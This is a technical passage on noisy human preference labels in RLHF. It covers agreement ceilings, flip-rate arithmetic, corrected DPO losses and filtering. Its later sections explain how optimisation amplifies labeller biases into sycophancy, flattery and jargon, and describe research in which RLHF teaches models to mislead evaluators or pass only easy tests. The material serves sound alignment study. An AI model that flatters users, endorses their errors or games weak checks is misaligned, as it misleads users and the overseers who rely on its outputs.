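OpenAI also measured how well reward models predicted these labellers' choices. It divided the labellers into five groups, trained models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 ± 0.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 ± 0.9% of those made by labellers in the left-out group. The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned was common to all the labellers.

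We can't tell from the published figures, 72.4% accuracy for the reward model and 72.6% agreement between labellers, whether the reward model was as good as the labels allowed. It was if labellers were unanimous on some comparisons and chose at random on the rest. If all comparisons were equally hard, the reward model would be choosing the right answer about 83% of the time, roughly as often as one labeller, and its measured accuracy could still rise by 11 points.

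A fourth label per item would settle the question. Four labellers would split evenly on about 11% of items if all items were equally hard, and on about 21% if some were unanimous and the rest were coin tosses. Three labels would not be enough, because all three labellers would agree on 59% of items in either case.

The summarisation data allow a rough version of this test, with a researcher as the fourth person. A single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labellers did so 77% of the time. Voting would not have raised agreement if labellers had disagreed only on pairs where each chose at random, and would have raised it to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard. The result is close to the second case, so if researchers and labellers were equally reliable, the ceiling for that data was probably nearer the top of its range.

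Labellers can also indicate which items are easy. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a test on HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which labellers state how strongly they prefer an answer. The researchers set aside one labeller at a time and kept the pairs on which the remaining labellers all chose the same answer. The stronger the remaining labellers' preferences were, the more often the one set aside agreed with them.

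Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed by simulation that a model can agree with labellers more than they agree with each other. They created two artificial labellers who gave yes-or-no labels with some randomness, and trained a simple classifier on 1,000 of those labels. Over 100 runs, the labellers' average kappa with each other was 0.16, while the classifier's kappa with the labellers was about 0.35. The classifier learned the more probable label for each item and gave it every time, without the labellers' randomness. It often still did better when the labellers had different thresholds for saying yes, but its agreement with them could fall below their agreement with each other when it lacked information that they used.

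### What extra votes buy

If errors are independent, a majority of three labellers is right with probability $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$, which is about 93% for $p = 0.836$. Five labellers reach about 97%. Now suppose a confident tone misleads every labeller on 10% of the items, so that each picks the wrong answer to those items with probability 0.836.

| Labels per item | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, misled on 10% of items |
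|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.6% | 76.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| 5 | 96.6% | 87.3% |
| 9 | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| No limit | 100% | 90% |

The agreement rate is 72.6% in both columns, because two people who tend to choose the same answer agree equally often whether that answer is right or wrong. Kappa and alpha cannot distinguish the columns either, because they use only the labels. To find the shared error, a developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as known answers or the judgement of someone who does not make the same mistake.

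High agreement on a balanced set of items shows that the labels contain little random error and that labellers read the instructions in much the same way, but the labels can still be wrong. Low agreement can come from random error, ambiguity or differing views among labellers. When labellers want different things, majority voting selects the more popular preference rather than correcting a mistake.

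Giving some items to the same labeller twice, a few weeks apart, can help narrow down the cause of a disagreement. A labeller who reverses an earlier choice was careless or undecided, while one who repeats it probably has a stable reason, good or bad. No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own earlier diagnosis of one borderline type of breast biopsy only 53% of the time.

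### A ceiling on the test and a ceiling on the model

A model's test score can stop rising because the test labels contain errors, even though the model is still improving. If each test item has one label, from a labeller who is right 83.6% of the time, a perfect model scores 83.6% and a model that is right 95% of the time scores 80.3%. Both scores understate the models' accuracy, and the real gap of 5 points between them shrinks to 3.4. The developer can raise this ceiling on the measured score by collecting more labels per test item. With the majority label of nine independent labellers as the answer key, the perfect model would score 99.2%.

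*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) argues that when a test uses aggregated human labels as the correct answers, a model's score can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. The bound holds in the example above because the model's errors are independent of the labellers' errors. It fails once the model has learned the labellers' mistakes.

The ceiling on the model is the best accuracy that training on the labels can produce. A model can average out independent errors over many similar items, though this takes more data, so those errors do not fix the ceiling at 83.6%. Shared errors do limit the ceiling. In the example with misled labellers, a model that learns their more popular choice on every item is right 90% of the time, however many labels the developer buys.

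When that model is tested with labels from the same group, it outscores a model that is always right. The scores are 83.6% and 76.9% against single labels, and 99.2% and 89.3% against the majority of nine labellers. The extra votes make the test more precise, but they also widen the wrong model's lead from 6.7 to 9.9 percentage points.

### Splitting the labellers to estimate the ceiling

Claims that an AI grader has matched or beaten human experts often rest on an uneven comparison, usually made with macro-F1. The F1 score for one verdict, such as "criterion met", is twice the number of items on which the grader and the experts both gave that verdict, divided by the number of times the grader gave it plus the number of times the experts did. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for "met" and "not met". On HealthBench it is more informative than plain accuracy, because a grader that called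 every criterion met would match 77% of the experts' verdicts.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against HealthBench's physicians, and 0.707 in a rerun on 3,000 cases for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. Borgohain and Mariathas rightly argue that the physicians' disagreement limits the score any grader could reach, but the limit is higher than one physician's score against another, for the same reason that InstructGPT's ceiling can be above 72.6%.

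In the Japanese study, nine AI graders matched the answer key on between 79.5% and 85.1% of items, and the physicians agreed with each other on 75.6%. The graders had an easier test, because a review panel had already settled the physicians' disagreements in the key, while each physician was compared with the other's uncorrected verdicts. If the panel changed only the disputed verdicts, the average physician matched the key on the 75.6% of items where the two agreed and on half of the rest, or about 88% in total, compared with about 85% for the best grader. This second comparison favours the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the key.

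A fairer test keeps each person's labels out of the reference used to score that person. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged answers to 159 questions. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling any criterion on which those two disagreed. The researchers would accept an AI grader if its macro-F1 reached the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its confidence interval included the physicians' mean. This rule is lenient because a small sample gives a wide interval, which is more likely to include the mean.

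To estimate the ceiling, a developer can split each item's labellers into two groups and score group A's majority label against group B's individual labels. Chance agreement within group A cannot raise this score. The estimate is too low on average, because the majority in a small group sometimes picks the less popular answer. Using the average majority share within one group instead gives too high an estimate. When three people each toss a coin, at least two always match and the majority share averages 75%, although nobody can predict the next toss more than half the time.

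If each group has three labellers, all items are equally hard, and labellers agree at the rate reported for InstructGPT, splitting gives a ceiling of 78.8% and the direct method gives 86.3%. The true ceiling is 83.6%.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) tested how far such estimates depend on the method. The main dataset was GoEmotions, in which an average of 3.4 people labelled the emotion in each short text. Inoshita split each text's labellers into two groups, estimated the lowest possible error rate from one group's labels and scored a widely available classifier against the other's. With the emotions sorted into seven classes, the classifier's error rate was 38.8%.

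Estimates of the lowest possible error rate, calculated from all the labels, ranged from 25.8% with the direct method to 39.1% with a method designed for small samples. Correcting the direct estimate for careless labelling lowered it to 19.7%. Depending on these choices, the estimated share of the classifier's errors that were unavoidable was between 38% and 103%. Inoshita treats a value above 100% as a sign that the estimate is wrong or that test labels have leaked into training, not as superhuman performance. The only claim that held up in every check was that at least about a third of the errors were unavoidable.

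Even that figure applies only to those labellers, instructions and categories. Better instructions could reduce the disagreement and raise the ceiling. More labels per item make the estimate more precise: the range for the ceiling was about 5 points wide on a dataset with 8.5 labellers per text, compared with 10 to 13 points on GoEmotions. A developer can't estimate the ceiling from single labels, but could buy 200 comparisons with eight labels each for the price of 1,600 with one label each.

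## Estimating what random labelling errors cost

Many preference datasets contain only one label per comparison, so a labeller's mistake goes into training uncorrected. A short calculation gives a first estimate of the harm random errors do.

### From a flip rate to a number of labels

Let the flip rate $e$ be the probability that the recorded choice is the opposite of the one the labeller would have made with full attention. If a share $q$ of attentive labellers would choose answer A, the share recorded for A is

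$$\tilde q = (1-e)\,q + e\,(1-q) = (1-2e)\,q + e$$

With a flip rate of $e = 0.2$, a 70% preference appears as 62%. In general, $\tilde q - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(q-\tfrac12)$, where $q$ is the true preference and $\tilde q$ is the one that appears in the labels. The more popular answer therefore stays ahead for any flip rate below one half, but its lead over an even split shrinks, in this example from 20 points to 12.

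A smaller lead takes more labels to detect. The random variation in a measured share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would with error-free labels. For $e = 0.2$ that is 2.8 times as many.

| Flip rate | How a 70% preference appears | Reward gap that best fits the labels | Labels needed, relative to no flips |
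|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 | 1 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 62% | 0.49 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 54% | 0.16 | 25 |
| 45% | 52% | 0.08 | 100 |

Independent flips at a rate below one half therefore increase the number of labels needed but do not by themselves limit how good the model can become. The table also implies that a developer who cuts the flip rate from 20% to 10% could pay nearly 1.8 times as much per label and still break even. If all comparisons were equally hard, InstructGPT's labellers would have been right 83.6% of the time, a flip rate of 16.4%, and OpenAI would have needed about 2.2 times as many labels as with perfect labellers.

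Flips also shrink the reward gap more for strong preferences than for weak ones. At a flip rate of 20%, no recorded share can exceed 80%. The reward gap for a 70% preference falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but the gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35. A letter that nearly every labeller would reject as dangerous then gets a reward only moderately lower than a clumsy one. Lowering the penalty weight $\beta$ can offset a uniform shrinkage of the rewards, but not this uneven one.

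Two theoretical studies find the same dependence on $e$. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a simplified language model trained with a corrected loss, and shows that the model's shortfall in average reward is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of comparisons. To keep that bound fixed as $e$ rises, $n$ must grow in proportion to $1/(1-2e)^2$.

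Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related losses without any correction. In their setting the prompts form two clusters, each with its own preferred answer, and training stops after a limited number of steps. With high probability, the error rate on new prompts stays under a small bound that does not contain $e$, as long as

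$$e \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant. The tolerable flip rate approaches one half as $N$ grows, but loosely packed clusters need far more data. Im and Li's experiments with Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern. However, the experiments used short statements about a model's persona, which are much easier to separate than two competent letters.

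### Why real training does worse

The calculation assumes that the developer can average over many labels. When each pair has one label, the model has to average over similar pairs instead, and a large network may memorise each label separately. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the expected training loss on an item $x$ as

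$$(1-\rho(x))\,L_{\text{clean}}(x) + \rho(x)\,L_{\text{wrong}}(x)$$

where $\rho(x)$ is the probability that its label is wrong. Training reduces the whole sum, so part of the effort goes into fitting wrong labels. When Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets, ordinary training predicted the clean test labels worse than all 16 noise-handling methods they tried. They trained only a small network on top of a frozen language model, and a full language model has much more capacity to memorise.

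Flips also tend to concentrate on hard pairs. Suppose labellers flip 20% of comparisons overall. If every pair has the same flip rate, collecting 2.8 times as many labels compensates for the flips. But the overall rate is also 20% if labellers never err on 60% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 40%. In that case, no number of labels will reveal the better answer for that 40%. On pairs where the flip rate exceeds one half, labellers share an error, and the calculation no longer applies.

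### Reward over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning adds to the damage because it favours high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Suppose the true quality of 100 candidate answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors follow the same distribution. The highest-scoring answer is, on average, 1.8 better than a typical answer and overrated by another 1.8, even though the model's errors average zero across all answers. If labellers flip 20% of the labels ($e = 0.2$) in a dataset of the same size, and this multiplies the reward model's errors by $1/(1-2e)$, or about 1.7, the top answer is only 1.3 better than a typical one and overrated by 3.6.

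Choosing the top answer still helps in this example. In practice, heavy optimisation can make answers worse, because it moves the model towards unusual text that no labeller compared, where the reward model makes larger errors. In this pattern, called reward over-optimisation, true quality rises and then falls while the reward model's score keeps rising.

OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the classic early study. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score roughly followed

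$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each method. The first formula describes picking the best of $n$ answers and peaks at $d = a/2b$. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline.

A reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs is an incomplete guide to the model it will train. Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, scoring the worse answer higher by a gap $g$ multiplies that answer's odds by $e^{g/\beta}$ (with $e$ here the base of natural logarithms), so one large mistake can do more harm than several small ones. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the size of such mistakes on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, in *Beyond Binary Preferences*. A standard Bradley-Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average gap of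 3.8. A model trained on graded preferences ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, these average gaps multiply the worse answer's odds by about 46 and 1.6. Some of the difference may come from the scale of the scores, since dividing all of the Bradley-Terry model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average gap to 0.5 without changing any ranking.

Pan and colleagues used reward models built with four methods to train Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA2-7B, then measured how often the trained models responded safely on three tests of harmful requests. The methods ranked in the same order for safety, on all six results, as they had for predicting clean labels. But the gains were not proportional. One method, CSGN, achieved 74% of the best method's improvement in predicting clean labels but only 4% to 38% of its improvement in safety. The reinforcement learning lasted only 20 steps,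 so it did not test heavy optimisation, and the safety score counted any refusal of a harmful request as a success without measuring helpfulness.

### Experiments that add wrong labels

Researchers can measure the effect of flipped labels directly by adding them to a dataset. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) did this for summaries and for dialogues with an assistant. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers treated these choices as correct, then corrupted some of them. They trained the language model on the resulting data with DPO and used the same reward model to measure how often its answers beat those of the starting model.

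Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by as much as 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%. The square law may explain this sudden drop. At 30% noise, 100,000 labels are worth about 16,000 clean ones, which may be plenty, but at 45% they are worth only about 1,000.

Gao and colleagues also compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found no significant difference at the same overall rate. A heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not reduce the damage from the noise, and more dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, made the results significantly worse.

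Newer tests use larger models and mostly promote a new method. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Every method tested did worse as the flip rate rose, and plain DPO was among the most sensitive. The paper's own method, which limits updates that conflict with the model's current ranking, did best at every rate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each pair is to be correctly labelled, flipped or tied, and reports that this method did best at every flip rate from 5% to 30% on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Both papers used uniform random flips, which are easier to model than the errors tired labellers make.

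Added flips also come on top of the errors already in the data. If labellers flipped a share $e_0$ and researchers flip another $e_1$ at random, the total share of wrong labels is $e_0 + e_1 - 2e_0e_1$. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flips 20% to 40% of the labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF). If a quarter of those labels were already wrong, flipping 20% brings the error rate to 35%, and the developer would need 11 times as many labels as with clean data, instead of the 2.8 times needed at a 20% error rate.

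Stated noise rates can also make the damage look worse than it is. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on seven-level labels, from much worse to much better, after replacing some with a level drawn at random. Only three of the seven levels favour the wrong response, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences.

| Labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
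|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at 25% matches the clean baseline, which is true on RM-Bench, a second public test, but not on RewardBench. The 4-point drop on RewardBench may be due to chance. In another experiment, they moved labels up or down by one level, and accuracy was 80.8% with 75% of the labels moved but 84.6% with all of them moved. That experiment provides little evidence about flips, because moving a label by one level can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it.

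### Noise estimates for public datasets

The easiest way to estimate noise is to measure how often labels disagree with a reference. Gao and colleagues collected published disagreement rates, including 19% to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The disagreement rate equals the flip rate only if the reference is always right. Errors in the reference usually make the disagreement rate higher than the flip rate.

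Pan and colleagues estimated label noise without reference labels. They used Cleanlab, an open-source program that flags a label when a classifier that was not trained on the item assigns unusually high probability to a different label.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
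| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flag means that the label was hard to predict, and Pan and colleagues describe flagged labels only as potentially noisy. Suppose 70% of people prefer warm replies, 30% prefer brisk ones, and nobody clicks the wrong button. A good classifier will predict the warm reply every time, so the program may flag the entire 30% although none of the labels are mistakes. Flags can also come from a poor classifier. One that has learned nothing will contradict about half the labels, which is close to the figure for SHP.

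Other published results suggest that the two highest figures overstate random error. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are random errors, an independent judge can match at most $1-e$ of the labels. For HH-RLHF, a 39% error rate would make that limit 61%, but in the figures Gao and colleagues collected, AI judges match 70% or more of the labels. For SHP the limit would be 52%, but a reward model matched about 74%, although it may have learned some of the labellers' predictable errors. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for HH-RLHF, which fits the AI judges' results better.

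The low figures are no more conclusive, because a classifier trained on labels with a consistent bias learns the bias and does not flag it. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, whose mistakes may be easier to predict than those of many different people.

A developer can estimate the overall error rate by having experts check random samples of the flagged and unflagged labels. If the program flags 40% of the labels, and the experts find mistakes in 30% of the flagged sample and 5% of the unflagged sample, the estimated error rate is $0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.05$, or 15%.

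### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can remove its average effect from the training loss. Let $L(c, r)$ be the DPO loss when the data records $c$ as the chosen answer and $r$ as the rejected one. The corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, known as robust DPO or rDPO, is

$$L_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L(c, r) - e\,L(r, c)}{1-2e}$$

Suppose the model's implied reward is 1 higher for the better answer than for the worse one. The DPO loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. With $e = 0.2$, the corrected loss is −0.02 for the correct label and 1.65 for the flipped one. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these average to 0.31, exactly the DPO loss on a correct label.

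An older alternative, conservative DPO or cDPO, uses $(1-e)\,L(c,r) + e\,L(r,c)$, which treats each label as only partly trustworthy. It makes the model less confident than plain DPO does, whereas rDPO makes it more confident. If every attentive labeller shares a preference, but 20% of the labels are flipped and there is enough data to average over, plain DPO predicts that preference with 80% probability, matching its share of the labels. Conservative DPO predicts 68%, because it discounts the labels for errors that have already lowered that share. The rDPO loss moves the prediction towards the true 100%.

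Removing the bias makes memorising individual labels more likely when data is scarce. Under plain DPO, a pair's gradient weight shrinks as the model fits its label. Under rDPO, the weight never falls below $e/(1-2e)$, which is one third for $e = 0.2$. Correct and flipped labels cancel out across many similar pairs, but if the model treats a pair as unique, training keeps increasing its confidence in that label, right or wrong. Conservative DPO with the same $e$ stops at 80% confidence in a label, which gives some protection against memorising.

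Both methods assume a single flip rate, below one half, for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues treat it as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. If the guess is too high, rDPO becomes overconfident. For example, if the guess is 20% but labellers flip only 10% of an easy group of pairs, the loss keeps falling without limit as the predicted preference grows. Chowdhury and colleagues report that rDPO performed better than DPO and cDPO on film reviews and HH-RLHF with added flips. In the tests for *CompassDPO*, both methods slowed the decline in performance, but it was still noticeable at higher flip rates.

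### Weighting labels by reliability

Some labellers make more errors than others, so a developer with several labels per item can estimate an error rate for each person. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that alternates between two steps. It estimates the true preference on each item from the votes and the labellers' current error rates, then updates the error rates to fit those estimates. If a labeller who is right 90% of the time disagrees with two who are each right 60% of the time, and both answers were equally likely at the outset, the method assigns an 80% probability to the first labeller's answer.

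The method then drops items that look like ties and gives less weight in training to items on which reliable labellers disagree, though never less than half the maximum weight.

With DPO on MultiPref, a dataset labelled by 227 people, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. But Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Removing the pairs that labellers marked as least certain raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%, about half of the method's gain.

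The largest improvement came on HelpSteer2, where weighting raised Llama's score with SimPO, another preference method, from 6.1% to 26.1%. That is still well below the 36.9% Llama scored before any of this training. HelpSteer2 does not identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one person.

The method assumes that each item has one true preference and that a labeller's error rates are the same on easy and hard items. It also discards a lot of data by treating more pairs as ties, whose share rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Some of these ties may be real disagreements rather than close calls.

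### Using graded preferences

Asking labellers how much better an answer is gives the reward model a way to treat a hesitant choice differently from a firm one. Afsharrad and colleagues model each grade as a range of reward gaps. If $s$ is the gap between the two answers' scores, and $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ are the ends of the range for the recorded grade, the loss is

$$L = -\log\big[\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)\big]$$

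The model learns the ends of the ranges along with the scores during training. A label of "slightly better" then pulls the score gap towards a small value instead of pushing it ever higher. The method doesn't need a preset flip rate. It assumes that labellers mostly confuse neighbouring grades and rarely reverse a strong preference, so it suits labellers who are unsure better than those who click at random.

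Afsharrad and colleagues compared this loss with simpler ones that rely on hand-picked numbers, including the margin loss Meta used for Llama 2. The best version of their loss came first in 7 of 12 combinations of training data, base model and test. Llama-3.1-8B trained on HelpSteer2 scored 84.3% on RewardBench with their loss, compared with 80.2% with the margin loss. But Zephyr-7B trained on the same data scored only 76.8% with their loss, compared with 80.7% with the best of the simpler losses. A developer who already collects grades can try the loss with little extra work, but it may not improve the results.

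### What filtering throws away

Filtering removes suspect pairs before or during training. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs in which one answer had at least a set probability of being better under the Bradley-Terry model. A threshold of 80% discarded more than half of the pairs and still improved the results when the noise fell mainly on close pairs. Filtering did not help with uniform flips, which are just as common among the pairs it keeps, and a threshold of 99% left too little data. These results are optimistic because Gao and colleagues calculated the probabilities with the same reward model that defined which answer was truly better, and a developer who had such a model could use it to correct the labels.

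Discarding half the labels can help when flip rates differ enough between pairs. Suppose 500 easy pairs have a flip rate of 5%, 500 hard pairs have a flip rate of 40%, and all of them bear on the same question. Weighted equally, the 1,000 labels are worth about 300 clean ones. The 500 easy labels alone are worth about 405, and giving the hard ones a small weight instead of none raises this to 425. If every pair had the same flip rate, discarding half the labels would halve their value.

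During training, Pan and colleagues' own method compares each item's label with the labels of items that have similar text, and leaves out the items whose labels fit worst. The share it discards equals Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, which for HH-RLHF would mean about 125,000 of the 321,600 items. With 20% of labels flipped, the squared error of the reward model's predictions on HelpSteer was 0.063 with this method, 0.066 with the best competing method and 0.083 with ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the errors were 0.057, 0.062 and 0.089 respectively.

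The method assumes that answers with similar text deserve similar labels. In the tenants' assistant, a polite, well-organised letter that cites the wrong deadline looks much like a good letter. If a lawyer correctly marks it down, the filter may discard the letter because its label differs from those of similar letters. The developer should have a lawyer read a sample of the discarded letters before training on the rest.

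## Finding the errors that labellers share

When most labellers make the same mistake, any method that relies on agreement, such as the filter just described, can treat the correct label as the faulty one. The reward model's loss does not distinguish a mistake that most labellers make from a preference that most of them hold, so developers end up training the language model to repeat the mistake.

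### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose labellers compare pairs of answers that are equally good, except that one flatters the user, and they pick the flattering one 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the score gap that best fits these choices is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. More labels would help if the errors were random flips, but here they only make the estimate of the labellers' bias more precise. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so a reward model might miss the bias, but with 10,000 the margin is only 1 point.

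Reinforcement learning then amplifies this preference. In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started by flattering half the time would end up flattering about 98% of the time. The table gives the results for other preferences and penalty weights, again starting from an even split.

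| Labellers who pick the flattering answer | Model flatters, β = 1 | Model flatters, β = 0.5 | Model flatters, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |

A preference for flattery can also outweigh quality. Suppose the plain answer is correct, the flattering one is wrong, and correctness adds 0.3 to the reward model's score. The wrong answer still scores about 0.105 higher. Labellers would choose it 53% of the time, but with $\beta = 0.1$ the trained model would give it 74% of the time.

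### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers, $m_0$ the average over the answers that correct the user, and $Z$ the average over all answers. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Then

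$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Training makes the model agree more often exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough to make $m_1$ larger. Suppose a tenth of the agreeing answers score 1 and the rest score 0, while every correcting answer scores 0.5. The agreeing answers then average only 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, training lowers agreement from 50% to 42%, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it raises agreement to 94%. A developer who looks only at average scores, or only at a lightly trained model, would miss the problem.

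Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly vanishes when the starting model almost never agrees, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. If optimisation is strong, the starting rate of agreement has to be very low for this to hold. In the 60% example with $\beta = 0.1$, a model that agreed 1% of the time before training would agree 37% of the time afterwards.

The researchers tested the theory on factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the error scored higher on average. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose with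 the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others.

Optimisation therefore pushed towards correcting the user on most prompts and towards endorsing the user's mistake on a large minority. The researchers had instructed a model to write the endorsing and correcting answers, so the 30–40% figure might differ for answers a model gives without such instructions. The experiment also tested reward models rather than labellers. For evidence about labellers, Shapira and colleagues rely on earlier work by Sharma and others, who found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

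### Length, jargon and confident tone

Earlier studies had found that labellers tend to prefer longer answers. This doesn't show that they like length itself, because longer answers often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated length from information by having a language model pad an answer with redundant phrases and then rewrite the padded text to be concise. Because the model had rewritten both versions, they differed mainly in length. The researchers made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each feature, and had three people judge each pair.

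The reward models and AI judges in the study preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. Across the five features, they disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. Part of this disagreement comes from the human votes, which no judge can reliably predict when people are split about evenly, as they were on the flattering versions.

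The study also traced the preferences back to the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind all four reward models, labellers had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. The figure for lists was 65.5%. A 54.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.18. If the reward model learned to score jargon itself that much higher, $\beta = 0.1$ would shift an even split between answers with and without jargon to 85% with jargon.

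People liked jargon less in the matched pairs than in the training data, probably because ordinary answers with jargon also tend to have other qualities, such as expertise. The reward models' preferences still differed from people's on more than half of the jargon pairs. A reward model can therefore learn a consistent error from individually correct labels, by scoring answers higher for their jargon when labellers preferred them for their expertise.

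There is less evidence about confident tone. DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that labellers mark down answers that admit uncertainty and so teach models to assert things they have no grounds for. The paper contains no experiment, but it usefully distinguishes a model's internal confidence from its wording. If a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 answers and gets 35 right, its confidence is accurate. If it states all 50 without qualification, readers will believe the 15 wrong ones.

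Of the features Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, jargon is the closest to confidence because it gives an impression of expertise, but a hesitant answer can also be full of jargon. Labels can also favour hedging, as InstructGPT's inconclusive lists of possibilities suggest. A developer should therefore measure whether their own labels favour confidence rather than assume that they do.

### Training against a judge who cannot check

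A careful reader can spot padding and flattery, but optimisation could do more harm by making wrong answers harder to detect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing people's judgements of a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

In the question-answering task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset in which several people had determined the correct answers without time limits. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

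The programming task used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed them all. The training reward imitated human evaluators instead of using their labels. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

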